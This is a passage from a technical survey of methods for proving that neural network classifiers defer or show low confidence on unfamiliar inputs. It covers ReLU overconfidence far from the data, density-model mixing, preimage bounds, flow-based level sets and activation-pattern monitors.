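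The letters raise a similar difficulty because a handwritten "o" may be identical to a zero, and "i" and "l" often look like a one. GOOD100 usually had low confidence on "o", which counts as a success because the image came from a set of letters, but would count as a failure if the same image had come from the digit set. No function of the pixels can satisfy both requirements, and a proof around the "o" would certify deferral on a legible zero. A radius of 0.3 makes such conflicts more likely because it allows every pixel to change by nearly a third of its range.

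Errors in assembling test sets have the same effect. In the case Balachandran traced, the supposed outliers were office memos, a class in the training data. Proofs around those images would have required the network to defer on documents it had learned to classify. The error arose when someone built a new test split; the developers of the original detection method had held out their unknown class correctly. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no such error. However, widely used outlier images do include objects from known classes. A 2023 audit led by Bitterwolf, which Balachandran cites, found such objects in more than half the images in some test sets.

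Even a perfectly labelled outlier dataset covers very few inputs. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a ball of radius 0.01 fills at most 0.02³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, or less than 10⁻⁵²¹⁹. If low confidence were proved in a ball around each of the 50 million training outliers, the balls would together fill less than 10⁻⁵²¹¹ of the space. Real inputs are also unlikely to land in the balls. Brightening a photograph by three of its 256 levels would move it out of its own ball, and so would most shifts of the camera.

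### Whether the guarantees carry over to new outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues address the coverage problem by measuring guaranteed AUC on outlier datasets that the network never saw in training. In most cases the values were useful. Meinke and colleagues likewise conclude that the guarantees generalise to unseen distributions.

The evidence for this is strong on some datasets. The house-number network trained on general photographs and reached a guaranteed AUC of 98.9 on classrooms and 73.5 on smooth random noise. GOOD80 on CIFAR-10 scored 55.9 on held-out images from its own training collection, 55.2 on classrooms and 38.0 on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, tripling the radius to 0.03 lowered GOOD80's guaranteed AUC only from 42.3 to 32.6.

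For the digit network, the guarantees were much weaker for outliers that resembled digits. Guaranteed AUC was 97.7 on held-out images from the training collection, but 3.3 on handwritten letters and 1.8 on characters from other alphabets. In use, a digit reader is much more likely to be given a stray letter than a photograph of a classroom. The network did learn to give letters low confidence, with an ordinary AUC of 99.0, but the proofs did not carry over to them.

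Only the proof method's success rate can carry over to new outliers, because each proof covers just the ball around one image, and the verifier needs that image before it can compute anything. Like any other test result, a high success rate on classrooms and flowers is measured on samples, so it supports a prediction about new outliers only if they resemble those samples. The theorems of Fang and colleagues rule out a general guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs.

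One could instead run the verifier on each input as it arrives, since interval bound propagation takes little compute. A low ceiling would show that no small change to the input could make the network act. But the network might produce an equally low ceiling around a blurred photograph of a dog, so a low ceiling would not show that the input was unfamiliar. A high ceiling would not show that the input was familiar either, because an outlier can resemble normal data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested this case with a detector that has a certified limit on false alarms. As an attacker moved outliers towards their nearest normal examples in feature space, the share that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while the limit on false alarms still held.

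## Proving deferral far from the training data

A designer who has no outliers to supply might still require the network to defer on every input far enough from all the training data. For the most common kind of network, this property is false if the system defers by a confidence threshold, even though the region is easy to write for a verifier. Defining the region seems to require no distribution, only the training inputs, a measure of distance and a minimum distance R. If the training inputs fit in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the inputs more than R outside it in the l-infinity norm are those with xᵢ > uᵢ + R or xᵢ < lᵢ − R for some coordinate i. Each of these conditions is a single linear inequality.

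### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with or without pooling.

The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many polytopes, and within each one every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Polytopes are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a polytope that it never leaves. There the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

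f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j,

where v_k and a_k are the weights and constant of class k in that polytope. For almost every x, one class has a larger v_k·x than all the others. Its lead then grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of ln 999 ≈ 6.9. If the gap starts at 0 and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network reaches 99.9% confidence after only about 14 units and 99.9999% after about 28.

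The two-neuron network from the section on known outliers grows more confident as inputs move outward in some directions, but not in others. Its logit gap is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. At the outlier (0.5, 0.5), the gap is 0 and confidence is 50%. At (4, 4), eight times as far out, the gap is 7 and confidence is 99.9%. But wherever x₁ < −|x₂|, both ReLUs output zero, so the gap stays at −1 and confidence at 73% however far out the input is. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no two classes have identical weights v in any polytope. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak assumption for a normally trained network.

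When the assumption holds, the deferral property is false for every R and every confidence threshold below 1, so a verifier can only refute it. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the problem farther from the data. Dividing by 1,000, for example, turns a distance of 14 units into 14,000. Other uncertainty measures may not help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several of them, including some that combine multiple ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data.

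An extra "defer" output can avoid the problem, because it may be the output that becomes largest along a ray. Suppose a network has one input x, its highest class output is always 2, and its defer output is |x|, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This network defers whenever |x| > 2, however far out x is. But the theorem doesn't establish which output becomes largest, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will be the defer output.

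Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random noise images before a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for a house-number classifier. They then trained networks to keep confidence low on noise images, even under adversarial attack. This raised the factor for digits to 3 × 10¹⁵ but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. In every case, a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence.

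Some systems receive inputs this far from the training data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that take time as an input alongside an MRI scan. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the recorded time points.

The behaviour comes from the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the theorem, which is about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) over the training inputs xₗ. Every term approaches zero as x moves away from the training inputs, so the logits approach one another. With ten classes, γ = 1, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%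 at any input more than 2.16 from all the training inputs.

### Mixing the classifier with density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtain this fading behaviour while keeping an ordinary ReLU classifier. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models: p_in for normal inputs and p_out for outliers. Write c_y(x) for the classifier's probability of class y, K for the number of classes, and λ for the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs. The combined output is

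p(y|x) = [c_y(x) · p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)].

Where normal inputs are much more likely than outliers, this is close to the classifier's own probability. Where outliers are much more likely, every class gets about 1/K. (ProoD later kept this form but replaced the density models with a discriminator.)

Let r(x) = p_in(x) / (λ · p_out(x)). Since c_y(x) is at most 1, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by λ · p_out(x) gives

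confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·r) / (1 + r) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + (K − 1)·r).

To prove low confidence far away, it is therefore enough to prove that r is small there, whatever the classifier outputs.

Both densities are Gaussian mixtures. The argument is easiest to follow with one Gaussian in each:

p_in(x) = A·e^(−d(x, μ)²/2σ²), p_out(x) = B·e^(−d(x, ν)²/2θ²),

where d is a distance and the outlier Gaussian is the wider one, so θ > σ. Write D for the distance from x to μ, and s for the distance between the two centres. The distance from x to ν is at most D + s. To get (K − 1)·r ≤ ε, it is therefore enough that

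D²/2σ² − (D + s)²/2θ² ≥ L, where L = ln[(K − 1)·A / (ε·λ·B)].

Because σ is smaller than θ, the left side grows roughly as D² and must eventually exceed L. Solving the quadratic and simplifying, with Δ = θ²/σ² − 1 and L ≥ 0, gives the sufficient condition

D ≥ s·(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ·√(2L/Δ).

Beyond this distance from μ, confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K. Adding the distance between μ and the nearest training input gives a threshold measured from that input instead.

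For example, with ten classes, ε = 0.1, λ = 1, σ = 1, θ = 2, a shared centre and one input dimension, A/B = 2 and the bound is 3.72, so confidence is at most 11% beyond that distance. Meinke and Hein's printed theorem has L where the steps of their proof give 2L. Using L in this example would put the boundary at 2.63, where confidence can still be 21.7%. Certificates computed from the theorem should therefore use 2L.

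The boundary also moves outward as the number of dimensions grows, because the narrow Gaussian's peak becomes much higher relative to the wide one's. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image, A/B is 2³⁰⁷² and the boundary is about 75 from the centre. A typical input from the normal Gaussian is about 55 from the centre.

Confidence tends to 1/K at infinity for any mixture of this form with wider outlier Gaussians. But the distance at which a designer can rely on this again depends on the data distribution. Meinke and Hein fit the Gaussians to the training images and to 80 Million Tiny Images, derive the distance d from the covariance of the training images, and assume λ = 1.

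### The guarantee for a ball

CCU also gives a bound on confidence throughout a ball of radius R around any point x₀. Within the ball, no centre μ_k is closer than d(x₀, μ_k) − R, and no centre ν_l is farther than d(x₀, ν_l) + R. Inserting these distances into the mixtures gives an upper limit on p_in and a lower limit on p_out. If b is the first divided by the second, then throughout the ball

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ).

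The computation needs no bound propagation because it doesn't use the classifier's internals. Since b grows with R, one can search for the largest ball that meets a chosen limit on confidence.

Meinke and Hein proved that confidence stays within a limit in balls around 200 images of uniform noise for each of five datasets. The limit was 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. They then attacked other methods inside the same balls. On all five datasets, attacks on a network trained with outlier exposure always found an image with higher confidence than the median normal image. None of the balls contained a training or test image, so the proofs didn't require the network to defer on any known normal case.

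The method had little effect on accuracy, with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. However, the network's confidence was also below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 test images. A system that used this limit as its threshold would defer on all 529.

### Why the guarantee was vacuous for l-infinity balls

When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared CCU with their own method, GOOD, CCU's guaranteed AUC was 0.0 on every outlier dataset in their main results. This is partly because CCU certifies ellipsoids, while the guarantee is for an l-infinity ball, which is a cube. CCU's regions are ellipsoids because it uses a Mahalanobis distance, and they are long in directions where training images vary a lot and thin where they vary little. To get a guarantee for the cube, CCU has to certify an ellipsoid large enough to contain it.

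A cube that allows each of d pixel values to change by ε fits inside an ellipsoid of radius ε·√(d/m), where m is the variance of the training images in the direction where they vary least. For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55. Meinke and Hein set m no lower than a millionth of the largest variance, so a step in the direction of least variance can measure 1,000 times as long as the same step in the direction of greatest variance. The resulting ellipsoid is so large that, even around uniform noise, the proved upper bound on confidence exceeded the highest confidence on any normal test image.

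For noise, the limitation was in the proof, since attacks could not raise CCU's confidence and its AUC under attack was 100. For outliers closer to the normal data, attacks did make the network fail. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, CCU's AUC fell from 93.0 on unmodified CIFAR-100 images to 23.3 under attack. For a digit classifier, the AUC on handwritten letters fell from 92.9 to 3.1. A verifier with a better-shaped region could therefore improve the result for noise, but not by much for letters.

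### A defer output that grows faster

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid density models altogether. "Point-estimated" means that the network has one fixed set of weights, unlike a Bayesian network. Their method, PreLoad, adds an output for outliers whose logit is

w·G(x)² + b,

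where G(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the square applies to each activation, and every weight in w is positive. The ordinary logits are linear in G(x). If G(x) grows along a ray, the squared term must eventually overtake them. Rashid and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra output wins far enough out along almost every ray.

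The theorem gives no distance at which this happens. Suppose that at distance t the two ordinary logits are 0.5t and 0, and the extra logit is 0.01t². The extra logit is the largest beyond t = 50, but at t = 25 the network still gives the first class a probability of 99.8%. A designer who needs deferral beyond a specific distance would have to verify it separately.

Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, keeps the logits bounded and so also stops confidence from tending to 1. This alone doesn't make a system defer, because if the largest possible logit gap is 10, confidence can still stay at 99.995% along an entire ray.

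Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise images by 10,000 or moved them 10,000 units in a random direction. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, PreLoad accepted none of these inputs. Outlier exposure accepted between 57% and 100%, depending on the dataset and the type of input. An ordinary extra class gave erratic results. On scaled noise, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, it accepted an average of 20% of inputs over five training runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, as would happen if one run accepted every input and the other four accepted none.

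These results don't carry over to realistic outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, PreLoad accepted 6.0% of images from six outlier datasets and the ordinary extra class accepted 5.7%. A third method, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the network's features, rejected every far-away input but accepted 38.0% of the realistic outliers.

### How far apart images can be

No image can be far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so two images are at most 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, and two CIFAR images are at most about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. Multiplying a noise image by 10,000 produces pixel values far outside the 0 to 1 range. A range check in ordinary code would reject all such inputs, as it would out-of-range aircraft measurements.

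Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to such a bounded domain, but overconfidence can still occur there. When they clipped their scaled noise images back into the valid range, ordinary networks had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Training on attacked noise reduced that share to between 0% and 50.2%, which is possible because the theorem doesn't force high confidence inside the cube.

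Distance from the training images mostly separates photographs from noise. In 3,072 dimensions, an image of uniform noise is nearly always a distance of at least 15 from any given image, and such noise makes up almost all of the cube's volume. A proof that the network defers on every image more than 15 from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would therefore cover nearly the whole cube.

The same proof could miss the unfamiliar photographs that matter. A photograph whose pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25 is only about 14 away from a plain mid-grey image. If the training set contains one such plain image, the region excludes every photograph of this kind, whatever it shows. Reducing the required distance brings more unfamiliar photographs into the region, but also more new photographs of dogs and trucks.

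### Computing where the network acts

A designer can avoid guessing where "far" begins by computing where the network acts and treating everything else as proved deferral. This reverses the usual query by starting from a set of outputs and finding all the inputs that lead to it, which are called its preimage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Proving deferral requires only an outer bound, a set S that contains every input on which the network acts, because the network then defers everywhere outside S.

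*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes such bounds with an algorithm called INVPROP. The paper considers a network with two class outputs, y₀ and y₁, and a defer output, y₂. The network acts when max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂. One extra ReLU layer turns this into a linear condition, because max(y₀, y₁) = ReLU(y₀ − y₁) + y₁.

The algorithm builds S, a polytope, by intersecting half-spaces. For each chosen direction c, it finds a number m such that c·x ≥ m for every input x on which the network acts. A higher m gives a tighter bound, but any valid m keeps all of those inputs inside S.

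INVPROP uses a Lagrange multiplier to find m. Suppose x lies between −10 and 10 in the earlier network, which acts when |x| − 2 ≤ 0. For any γ ≥ 0, adding γ(|x| − 2) to x can't increase the total wherever the network acts, so the minimum of x + γ(|x| − 2) over the whole range is a lower limit on x at those inputs. With γ = 0 the limit is −10, which is useless. With γ = 0.5 it is −6, and with γ = 1 it is −2, which is exact. INVPROP adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent to raise the limit.

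In a deep network, the algorithm also needs limits on each hidden neuron. Standard bound propagation computes these forward from the input region, which here is the entire input range, so the limits are very loose. INVPROP also uses the output condition and goes over the layers repeatedly. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x between −2 and 2, where the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone doesn't narrow x. The output condition, used without the link between the two neurons, gives only x ≤ 1.02. Together they narrow x to between 0 and 0.01.

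### The out-of-distribution experiment

Kotha and colleagues tested the method on a network with two inputs. The normal data formed two clusters, and the training outliers were random points not too close to any normal point. They used 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles to bound the set of inputs on which the network acts. The table compares the area of each bound with the area of the true set, which they estimated from a million samples.

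| Method | Input branching | Area of bound / area of true set | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | No | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | No | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | Four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.0 |

Mixed-integer programming treats each ReLU exactly, but its bound is 47% too large because the bound is an intersection of half-planes, which is always convex, and the true set is not convex. Input branching splits the plane into quadrants, bounds the set in each and takes the union, which need not be convex. The remaining 14% excess is area where the network defers but the certificate doesn't prove that it does.

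The published description is not entirely clear about the output condition. In the main text, the network counts as acting when a class output exceeds the defer output, but an appendix mentions a threshold of 90% confidence that the input is in-distribution. These conditions define different sets of inputs, so a certificate should state which one it uses.

Kotha and colleagues call their two-dimensional experiment a proof of concept, and higher dimensions are far harder. Splitting every coordinate once gives 4 pieces in two dimensions but more than 10⁹²⁴ for a CIFAR image. In higher dimensions, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with boxes and to struggle with shapes such as spheres. A ball in 100 dimensions fills almost none of the tightest box around it, so the box would be a very loose bound. INVPROP did help verify an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input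 values, but the queries were about robustness to small changes in given images.

Newer methods can also bound the set from inside. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) computes linear functions that lie below and above the network's output. Where the lower function satisfies the output condition, the network must satisfy it too. Applied to the condition for acting, this gives a region where the network provably does not defer. A designer needs such a region to rule out a network that defers on everything. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that sound outer bounds still scale poorly, and instead returns polytopes whose guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which is weaker than a proof for every input.

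### Comparing the computed region with the data

INVPROP computes its region from the weights, the output condition and the limits on the input, without using any information about the data distribution. The designer no longer has to choose a deferral region in advance, but still has to decide whether the computed one is right.

In the blood test, the network with a logit gap of 4x acts on every reading outside the interval from −0.549 to 0.549. The right interval depends on the variance s, which the computation doesn't use. The computation would also show that the network acts on a reading of 10. A designer who knows that healthy and sick patients rarely have readings above 4 can recognise this as a mistake, but that knowledge comes from patient data.

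When a network has two input dimensions, the designer can plot the region over the data and look for places where the network acts but no training points lie. This isn't possible with 3,072 dimensions. The designer can run the network on known cases to see which ones it defers on, but that is ordinary testing and needs no preimage. The outer bound adds information about inputs nobody has collected, and the designer has no data to show whether deferring is right for those inputs.

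## Defining the region with a density model or with activation patterns

A verification query can contain a neural network trained to approximate a data distribution, though not the distribution itself. The designer then defines the region by constraining that network's values instead of the raw inputs. Researchers have done this with separate models of the input density and with the classifier's own hidden layers.

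### Level sets as linear constraints

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, design a density model specifically for verification queries. It is a flow, an invertible neural network F that turns random points z from a simple base distribution into realistic data x = F(z). The points z form the latent space. Because F is invertible, one can also run it backwards and compute the density of any input:

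p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where p_B is the base density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹ at x. The determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches volume near x.

In most flows the determinant varies from place to place, so a high-density region of the data need not correspond to a high-density region of the latent space. VeriFlow keeps the determinant constant. Its main building block, additive coupling, splits its input into two parts, a and b, and returns a and b + m(a), where m is a ReLU network. This preserves volume, and subtracting m(a) undoes it, however complicated m is. The other layers are linear, so the whole flow is piecewise linear, as many verifiers require. Because the determinant is constant, the density at x is a fixed multiple of the base density at z.

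The linear constraints come from the choice of base distribution. Its density depends only on a norm of z and falls as the norm grows, so each high-density set consists of every z whose norm is below some radius. With the l1 norm, |z₁| + … + |z_d|, or the l-infinity norm, that set is a polytope.

A two-dimensional Laplace base has density ¼·e^−(|z₁| + |z₂|). The probability that |z₁| + |z₂| is at most r is 1 − (1 + r)·e^(−r), which reaches 0.95 at r = 4.744. The 95% set is therefore the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 4.744, defined by four linear inequalities.

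Now let the flow be x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ + 2|z₁|, which bends the diamond into a V. The inputs (3, 6) and (−3, 6) come from the latent points (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which have norm 3, so both are inside. The input halfway between them, (0, 6), comes from the latent point (0, 6), which has norm 6, so it is outside. No single box or polytope in the original coordinates could include the first two inputs and exclude the third.

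To check that a classifier f satisfies an output condition Q on all typical inputs, the designer asks:

for all z: if |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 4.744, then Q(f(F(z))).

A verifier can treat F followed by f as one network whose input region is the diamond. Earlier specifications used other generative models, such as generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Abu Zaid and colleagues prefer a flow because the other models do not ensure that rare data come from the outer parts of the latent space, so a limit on z has no definite probability.

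Readers can misinterpret a certificate of this kind if they don't check which probability it refers to. The paper defines the set with parameter q as the high-density set that has probability q, but its passage on robustness describes the same set as containing a fraction 1 − q of the data. With q = 0.95, the radius is 4.744 under the definition and 0.355 under the other description.

### The low-density side

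Deferral concerns the inputs outside the diamond:

for all z: if |z₁| + |z₂| > 4.744, then f(F(z)) defers.

This region is harder to specify because it is not convex. In two dimensions it is the union of four half-planes, one beyond each side of the diamond, and a proof needs a query for each. In d dimensions the l-infinity norm gives 2d half-spaces and the l1 norm gives 2^d. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that is 1,568 queries with the l-infinity norm and about 10²³⁶ with the l1 norm.

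Computing the norm inside the query avoids listing the half-spaces. Two ReLUs can compute each |zᵢ|, so a small extra network can output the l1 norm, and the region becomes a single inequality on that output. This shortens the query, but it may still be hard to solve because the verifier may have to split on the added ReLUs.

Describing the inside of the diamond takes no extra ReLUs, only a new variable uᵢ for each coordinate and the 2d + 1 linear inequalities uᵢ ≥ zᵢ, uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r. The same method doesn't work for the outside, because a solver could push the sum above r by choosing large uᵢ even when z is small.

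The low-density region is also unbounded, since it contains every input far enough from the data. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, a ReLU classifier that defers when its confidence falls below a threshold will therefore nearly always violate the property. The designer has to bound the region. For images, this can be done by requiring every pixel of F(z) to lie between 0 and 1, which adds only linear constraints on the flow's output.

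F is continuous, so it maps the diamond to a connected region. If healthy and sick patients form two distant clusters, the modelled 95% region must include a bridge between them, where the query will not require deferral. Training a separate flow for each class removes the bridge. An input is then unfamiliar only if it lies outside every class's region, so a deferral query for ten digits needs ten inverse flows that share one input. The flow also estimates density in the coordinates of the input file, so the region still depends on how engineers chose to record the data.

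### A test of confidence in the tail

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024), an earlier version of the work, contains an experiment close to a deferral query. The experiment used handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, a separate flow for each digit, and classifiers with about 90% accuracy. The property required a classifier to have low confidence on atypical inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe the region of atypical inputs as the 9% tail of the distribution, with the last 1% trimmed to keep it bounded.

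The verifier refuted the property for both digits shown, 0 and 9. Without a flow, its counterexamples were noise images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, while with the flow they were odd-looking digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues think the labels on these digits are reasonable but the high confidence is a sign of poor calibration.

One could also conclude that the region was wrong. If the tail means the inputs between the 90% and 99% sets, the region in the two-dimensional Laplace example would be the ring 3.890 < |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 6.638. With an accurate flow, 9% of genuine digits fall in such a ring, so a network that passed the test would defer on all of them, legible or not. Stray letters, static and other inputs far from the data would mostly lie beyond the outer edge, where the trimming excludes them. The query therefore covers unusual members of the familiar class and omits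 the inputs that most need a human.

Two details of the write-up affect what a proof would have meant. The text describes the region as the tail in one place and as the 1% most typical images in another. The confidence measure is the predicted digit's score minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine scores, rather than a softmax probability. This measure has the advantage of being linear, but adding 50 to all ten scores raises it by 5 and leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so a limit on one does not imply a limit on the other.

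### How well the flow matched the data

The 2026 paper describes how to check the model before relying on it. The check involves passing real data backwards through the flow and testing whether the resulting latent points look like draws from the base distribution, treating their norm and direction separately.

For the norm, Abu Zaid and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the digit 0 it was 0.0375, which was not significant (p = 0.152). At any radius, the share of sampled zeros inside therefore differed from the intended share by at most 3.75 percentage points, so a set meant to hold 95% of zeros held between 91.25% and 98.75% of those sampled. The other digits gave similar results, although not all met the acceptance criterion.

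The latent points did not pass the tests of direction. In a radial distribution, each latent coordinate is positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 coordinates passed a test for this. A test of whether the points are spread evenly over all directions gave a p-value of numerically zero. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the modelled sets contain the true high-density data very well but probably also contain out-of-distribution inputs. The findings don't quite establish the first claim, because a set can hold the right share of the data, include some empty space and still miss a few of the densest inputs.

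If the set of typical inputs is too large, proving that a network behaves well on all of them becomes harder, but the extra inputs do no other harm. A deferral property instead applies to the complement of the set, so it leaves out every unfamiliar input that the model wrongly counts as typical. The proof then doesn't require the network to defer on those inputs.

High-dimensional geometry makes this kind of error likely. With a Laplace base in 100 dimensions, the l1 norm of a random latent point is typically about 100. The set that should hold the 1% most typical inputs contains every point with a norm up to about 78. One of those points has a first coordinate of 78 and zeros elsewhere, but a random point has only about a 10⁻³⁴ chance of a first coordinate that large. The flow had no training data near such a corner. Abu Zaid and colleagues found in 2024 that images generated from these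 corners were often out-of-distribution, and that solvers tend to pick counterexamples from them.

They reduced the problem by giving the norm a log-normal distribution with parameters 1 and 0.5. The median norm is then 2.7 and the 1% set reaches only 0.85, so its corners lie at 31% of the typical norm instead of 78%. They call the calibration of density level sets a neglected problem that needs more systematic research.

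The published experiments do not include a proof over a complete level set. The 2024 proofs covered only part of the 1% set, because the verifier ERAN uses shapes called zonotopes, which cannot represent the full l1 set. As the region grew, the constraint-based verifier Marabou reached its 200-second time limit at a size that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

The 2026 experiment aimed to prove that a small classifier is robust, keeping its answer under changes of up to 0.001 around every typical zero. The verifier, Marabou, behaved erratically with several networks in one query, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the level set with a small central box that held less than 1% of it. Marabou then finished in 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate proofs around single images. The researchers acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic for the full set.

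### Activation patterns as regions

The classifier's hidden layers can also define a region. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses neural activation patterns for this. A pattern consists of two lists of ReLUs, A and D. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is active (has a positive output) and every neuron in D is inactive. Neurons on neither list can be active or inactive.

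To find a pattern for the digit 1, one runs the training images of that digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. Given a parameter δ, a neuron goes into A if it is active on at least a fraction δ of the images, and into D if it is active on at most a fraction 1 − δ of them. Lowering δ adds neurons to A and D, which makes the region smaller.

The two-neuron network from the section on known outliers gives an example of such a region. Its hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The pattern "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" holds where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂, which is a wedge. Both (0, 1) and (0, 1,000,000) are in it. A pattern records which side of each neuron's boundary an input is on, but not how far away it is, so a pattern alone can't rule out inputs far from the data.

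Geng, Le and colleagues chose patterns because small balls cover so little. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later reported that balls of radius 0.2 around reference images contained none of the MNIST test images. Patterns cover far more. The table totals the 2022 counts for the 10,000 test images. At δ = 0.99 and below, no input can follow the patterns of two digits, so the last column is exact for those values.

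| δ | Follow their own digit's pattern | Follow another digit's pattern | Follow no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 43 to 251 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 2,161 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 7,075 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 9,222 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every possible input that follows the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Marabou also helped show that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. Neither result carries over to δ = 1.00, where for any two patterns there are inputs that follow both.

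The last column is the false-alarm rate on ordinary digits for a system that defers on every input that follows no pattern. With the patterns that support the proofs, the system would send 21.6% of ordinary digits to a human. At δ = 1.00 the rate is at most 2.5%, but the patterns then also cover adversarial images that the network misclassifies.

On CIFAR-10 no neuron behaves the same way on all training images of a class, so the δ = 1.00 pattern does not exist. Geng, Le and colleagues combined looser patterns with balls around seven images. They verified three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, each against only one wrong label. They don't report how many test images follow these patterns.

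Geng, Wang and colleagues later reduced the number of neurons in the patterns. Their most thorough algorithm removes one neuron at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the proof still succeeds. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. In a four-layer network trained on breast cancer data, patterns of about 100 neurons shrank to about 30, and coverage rose from about 80% to about 95%.

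These larger regions suit a designer who wants to certify predictions, but they can be worse for one who wants the network to defer on unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm keeps a neuron only if it is needed to prove that the label is constant, regardless of how familiar the inputs are. For the digit 0, the region's estimated volume grew by a factor of about 10⁸, while its coverage of zeros rose by 27 percentage points. Most of the added volume therefore probably contains nothing that resembles a zero, and an unfamiliar image that falls there still follows the pattern.

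Geng, Le and colleagues use the term "unspecified region" for the inputs that fall outside every pattern, and their proofs do not cover these inputs. An ordinary classifier still picks a label for them. To make the system defer instead, the designer has to add a separate component that checks each incoming input against the patterns.

### Monitors for activation patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) had already built such a component, called a runtime monitor. After training, it stores the on-off pattern of one late layer for each correctly classified training image. When a new input arrives, it compares that input's pattern with the stored patterns for the predicted class, and warns if the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than γ neurons. The table gives their MNIST results. The last column is the share of the network's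 errors that triggered a warning, calculated as the warning rate times the share of warnings that were errors, divided by the network's overall error rate of 1.19%.

| Allowed difference γ | Images with a warning | Warnings on misclassified images | Share of all errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

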